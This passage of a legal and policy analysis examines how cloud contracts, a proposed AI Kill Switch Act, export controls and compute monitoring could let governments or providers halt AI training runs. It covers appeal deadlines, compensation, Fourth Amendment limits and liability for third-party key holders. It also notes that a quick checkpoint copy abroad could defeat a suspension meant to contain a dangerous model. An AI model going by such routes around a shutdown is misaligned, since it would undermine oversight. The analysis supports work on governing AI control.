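AWS can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably determines that the customer's work "could" expose AWS or anyone else to liability. This ground is very broad, and a letter of concern from a regulator might be enough to meet it. AWS can also end the contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". By contrast, it promises to disclose customers' data to a government only if the law or a binding order requires it. An official who can't get a customer's data by asking might still be able to get its training run stopped by asking, and the developer would have no order to appeal.

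Microsoft's power to suspend is narrower, but the 60-day limit puts a training run at risk. If Microsoft suspended a developer over conduct that a regulator was still investigating, the developer might not be able to resolve the matter within 60 days. Microsoft could then delete the checkpoints, which would turn a reversible stop into a permanent loss. Microsoft may also end a subscription that it has suspended more than twice in 12 months.

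A separate AWS clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, gives customers 90 days to retrieve their data unless a government order forbids it or AWS could become liable. A developer that lost access because of a government order might therefore lose the 90 days too.

The limits on damages would prevent a developer from recovering most of its losses. Even without the exclusions, the amount it could recover would depend on what it had already paid. AWS normally bills monthly, so a new customer that lost access to its chips in the third week might have paid nothing. AWS can also charge fees during a suspension, although it may choose not to.

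### What a developer should negotiate

A company that rents tens of thousands of chips can usually negotiate better terms. A long notice period for ending the contract, such as the 90 days that Anthropic and SpaceX reportedly agreed on, doesn't help if another clause lets the provider suspend at once. The developer could ask the provider to:

- act on a government demand only if it is legally binding, and give the developer a copy unless the law forbids it;
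- stop only the job or account that the order names;
- allow 30 minutes to save a checkpoint, unless the order requires an immediate stop;
- preserve the checkpoint throughout the suspension and for 90 days afterwards, even if the two sides are arguing over a bill;
- hold the chips in reserve for two weeks at a reduced rent;
- pay a fixed sum for each day of a suspension that it had no right to impose;
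- accept a decision from an emergency arbitrator within 48 hours.

At $25 per terabyte a month, storing the 196 terabytes of checkpoints in the earlier example would cost about $4,900 a month, or about 90 seconds' rent on the 100,000-chip cluster. Reserving the chips for two weeks would cost each company about $34 million if they split the rent equally. A provider is therefore likely to agree to preserve the checkpoints but resist reserving the chips.

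The provider will also want protection from liability when it obeys a binding order in good faith, because otherwise it might delay a genuine suspension for fear of paying damages. It should have to preserve the checkpoint, but not hand over a copy that would let the developer get around the suspension.

Providers can also restrict a customer without a government asking them to. Chavez cites SpaceX's limits on Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service. He recommends that customers have enforceable rights to leave a provider and move their data elsewhere.

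### Two customers that went to court

AWS cut off the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because of violent posts by Parler's users. Parler made an emergency request to a federal court in Seattle to restore its service, arguing partly that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request on January 21, without deciding the whole case. She found Parler unlikely to win its contract claim because other clauses let AWS suspend or end the service immediately. The current AWS terms still include both a 30-day period for fixing breaches and a power to suspend immediately, so a developer that relied on the 30 days could lose for the same reason.

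In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, before the court had ruled. The lawsuit may have helped Nayara regain access, but it set no precedent on whether a provider can apply one region's sanctions to a customer in another.

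Both companies mainly needed ordinary computing services. Parler was back online with another host about a month later, but an AI developer might need much longer to find 30,000 available chips.

### Appealing against a shutdown order

The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies a way to challenge an emergency order, although it is doubtful that such an order could stop training at all. Suppose that it could, and that an order halted a 90-day run on the 100,000-chip cluster on day 30. Under Lieu's bill, the following deadlines would apply:

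| Day of the run | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 32 | The developer must ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, within 48 hours of the order |
| 37 | The Secretary must decide, within five days of the request |
| 90 | The developer must ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider doesn't pause the order. If both sides took all the time allowed, the chips would sit idle for a week, at a direct cost of about $34 million. A developer that filed within four hours could still wait just over five days, at a cost of about $25 million. The Secretary who issued the order also decides the request, and an unanswered request counts as refused, so the developer might never get an explanation.

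The court would have no deadline to rule, and an ordinary appeal takes months, so the developer would need the court to pause the order in the meantime. The bill neither provides for nor forbids such a pause. Under Nken v. Holder (2009), judges consider whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and how a pause would affect others and the public. They might be reluctant to overrule the Secretary on whether an AI system was out of control.

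The developer may also have to choose between asking the Secretary to reconsider and going to court first, though the bill doesn't clearly require it to ask the Secretary first. In Clifton Power v. FERC (2002), the same appeals court held that an order isn't final for a company that has asked the agency to reconsider it. If the developer filed both requests at once, the court might dismiss its case as premature.

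Automatically pausing an emergency order during an appeal would defeat its purpose, since a dangerous training run could continue for months. The order's larger flaw is that it has no expiry date. An emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could apply the same limit here and require the Secretary to present evidence to a judge for any extension.

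Under the bill, only the company that received the order could appeal. A cloud provider with idle chips or a hospital that relied on the model would have no right to appeal. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the Secretary to publish it.

Still, these procedures are better than those behind the June order against Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review, and Chavez notes that officials can revoke an export license without notice. Lieu defends his bill by arguing that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," which is also a good reason to fix the bill's gaps before anyone uses it.

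### Due process and compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process before the government deprives anyone of property. That normally means a hearing first, but the Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), it upheld a law that let officials halt dangerous mining immediately. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days, much as developers could under the AI Kill Switch Act.

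The lack of a prior hearing therefore probably wouldn't make the bill unconstitutional. A developer would do better to argue that its terms are too vague. The Court in Hodel relied partly on the mining law's specific standards, and an AI system that pursues an unintended "goal" is much harder to identify than an unsafe mine. The bill also requires a hearing before any fine but not before a shutdown order, which could cost the developer $4.8 million a day.

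The bill provides no compensation, even for a mistaken order. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but a temporary restriction often doesn't count as a taking. In Tahoe-Sierra (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Under the test from Penn Central (1978), courts must weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

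A developer would probably receive no compensation for a two-week suspension, because it would still have its checkpoint and could resume training. It would have a stronger claim if officials seized its chips for their own use or permanently destroyed the checkpoint.

If the government had to pay compensation for every suspension, it might be too cautious about ordering them, but without any such duty it has little financial reason to avoid needless ones. A compromise would be to pay for idle chips, but not lost profits, if a court found that the order had no reasonable basis.

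### When a provider searches for the government

A government also has to find the training run it wants to stop. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the US government but not by private companies, so a provider can inspect a customer's work for its own reasons and report what it finds. But if the provider's main purpose is to help the government, it can legally become a government agent, and its inspection may then need a warrant. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies this rule to providers that look for large or dangerous training runs.

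Federal appeals courts use different tests. Some ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own interests. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government, and treat any one of these as enough.

Most of the cases concern scans for images of child sexual abuse. In United States v. Miller (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned its customers' files. Federal law required Google to report any abuse images it found, but not to look for them.

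By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the government could probably require providers to report dangerous training runs they already know about. A duty to search customers' files would be riskier. Providers monitor how much computing their customers use, but Lu found no public sign that they inspect the models being trained. If they started inspecting models only because of a new law, they would struggle to show a business reason for doing so.

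Legal protection also depends on the type of information. Courts give little protection to records that a company keeps for ordinary business, so a provider could probably report chip use, payments and internet addresses. Encrypted training data and weights are more likely to be protected, although courts haven't settled this. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no right to privacy because it resembles translating a text into another language. Lu finds this argument less convincing today, partly because the Supreme Court has since recognised that a phone can reveal far more about someone than an ordinary container can.

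If a provider's software automatically flags a run and an official opens the files before any employee has looked at them, the official may learn more than the provider knew, so opening the files could count as a new search. In the image cases, two appeals courts treated this as a new search and two did not. It would be safer for the provider to have its own staff review the run first, but it also needs a business reason for that review.

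A customer can consent to searches in its contract, but courts disagree on whether general terms of service are enough. Lu found that AWS, Microsoft and Google don't say in their terms that they will monitor customers' content for law enforcement. A clear clause in a negotiated contract would be stronger evidence of consent.

Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that decrypts customers' data would violate the First Amendment, because the government would be compelling the provider to express something in code. Requiring a provider to report how many chips are in use would probably be lawful, since that is a plain fact, but requiring it to judge whether a model could help hackers is more open to challenge.

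The Fourth Amendment makes it harder to stop one model without suspending the customer's whole account, because the provider may have to inspect encrypted work to find that model. Attestation could identify the right job without exposing the customer's data.

### What a key holder would be liable for

A neutral company that held the keys to a run would work much like an escrow agent, who keeps money or software for two parties and releases it on agreed conditions. It would need a contract with the developer, the provider and any regulator involved. The contract would have to settle:

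- who can give instructions, and how the key holder verifies them;
- how quickly it must act;
- whether it checks only that an instruction is genuine, or also whether it is justified;
- how it backs up the keys, and who replaces it if it resigns or goes bankrupt;
- who pays for mistakes.

A key holder that checks only whether instructions are genuine needs no expertise in AI and makes no political decisions. If it also judges whether a suspension is justified, it can protect the developer from an abusive order, but both sides have more reason to sue it.

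Liability rules will influence what the key holder does. Suppose it receives a stop order that it thinks is 80% likely to be genuine. If it obeys a forged order, it owes the developer $10 million, but it pays nothing for ignoring a genuine one. Obeying would cost it $2 million on average, so a key holder that considered only its own finances would refuse. If it were liable only for refusing genuine orders, it would obey almost any plausible forgery. A better rule would make it pay if it skipped the agreed checks and then either obeyed a forged order or refused a genuine one.

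The contract can't limit claims by people who aren't party to it. If the key holder refused a genuine order and the model later harmed someone, the victim might sue. The victim would have to show that the key holder owed them a duty and that its refusal caused the harm, which may be difficult when the developer built the model. A statute could protect key holders that followed the agreed procedure, but the AI Kill Switch Act contains no immunity for anyone who carries out an order.

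Losing the key could be the most expensive mistake. A full 90-day run on the 100,000-chip cluster costs $432 million in chip time alone. If the key holder charged $1 million a year and capped its liability at a year's fees, as cloud providers do, the developer could recover about 0.2% of that cost. The developer should insist on insurance and tested backups.

If a federal agency had the power to suspend access, the developer would have even less protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally bars claims for damages over officials' policy judgments, so the agency might owe the developer nothing for a mistaken decision to stop a training run.

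### Opposite orders from two governments

A provider or key holder that operates in several countries may receive conflicting orders. Chavez gives the example of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It corrected that statement after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

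Cloud companies have tried to reassure European customers by changing how they are organised. EU residents operate AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which has separate management. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders to suspend its European operations. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to suspend those operations.

Chavez argues that these measures can't prevent a cutoff, because a US sanctions order overrides any contract. They can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide, and give the customer grounds to challenge it. Even a one-day delay may give a developer enough time to copy a checkpoint to another country. That helps if the order is a political attack on an ally, but it undermines a suspension meant to contain a dangerous model.

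European ownership doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a European company may still depend on American chips, software and updates.

Suppose a key holder in Frankfurt has an American parent company. The US government orders the key holder to withhold a key, and a German court orders it to release the same key. Whichever order it follows, it may break the other country's law. It could ask either government for an exemption, but it would have to withhold or release the key while it waited, and that choice would determine whether the training run continued.

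The EU's blocking statute addresses a similar conflict by forbidding European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland (2021), a telephone company had cut off an Iranian bank that was subject to such sanctions. The EU's highest court held that the company might have to prove it had a reason other than the sanctions, and that national judges had to weigh the losses it would suffer by keeping the customer. At the time, the statute mainly covered sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so it offered no general protection against American orders about AI.

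The contract can name the court whose orders the key holder will follow, but this won't protect the holder from penalties in another country. Choosing a key holder with no staff, assets or parent company in the states most likely to disagree would be safer. If several holders share control, each can obey its own government, and the quorum rule determines whether the training run continues.

The contract should also specify whether the run pauses or continues until the conflict is resolved. As with a quorum rule, the choice depends on whether stopping a permitted run or continuing a forbidden one would do more harm.

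Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance on when they may cut off each other's companies. Chavez wants the United States to give trusted partners notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in a narrowly defined emergency, and to use a full cutoff only as a last resort. He also wants Congress to eventually write these limits into law. American officials have called their promise to keep supplying chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", but a later administration could withdraw it.
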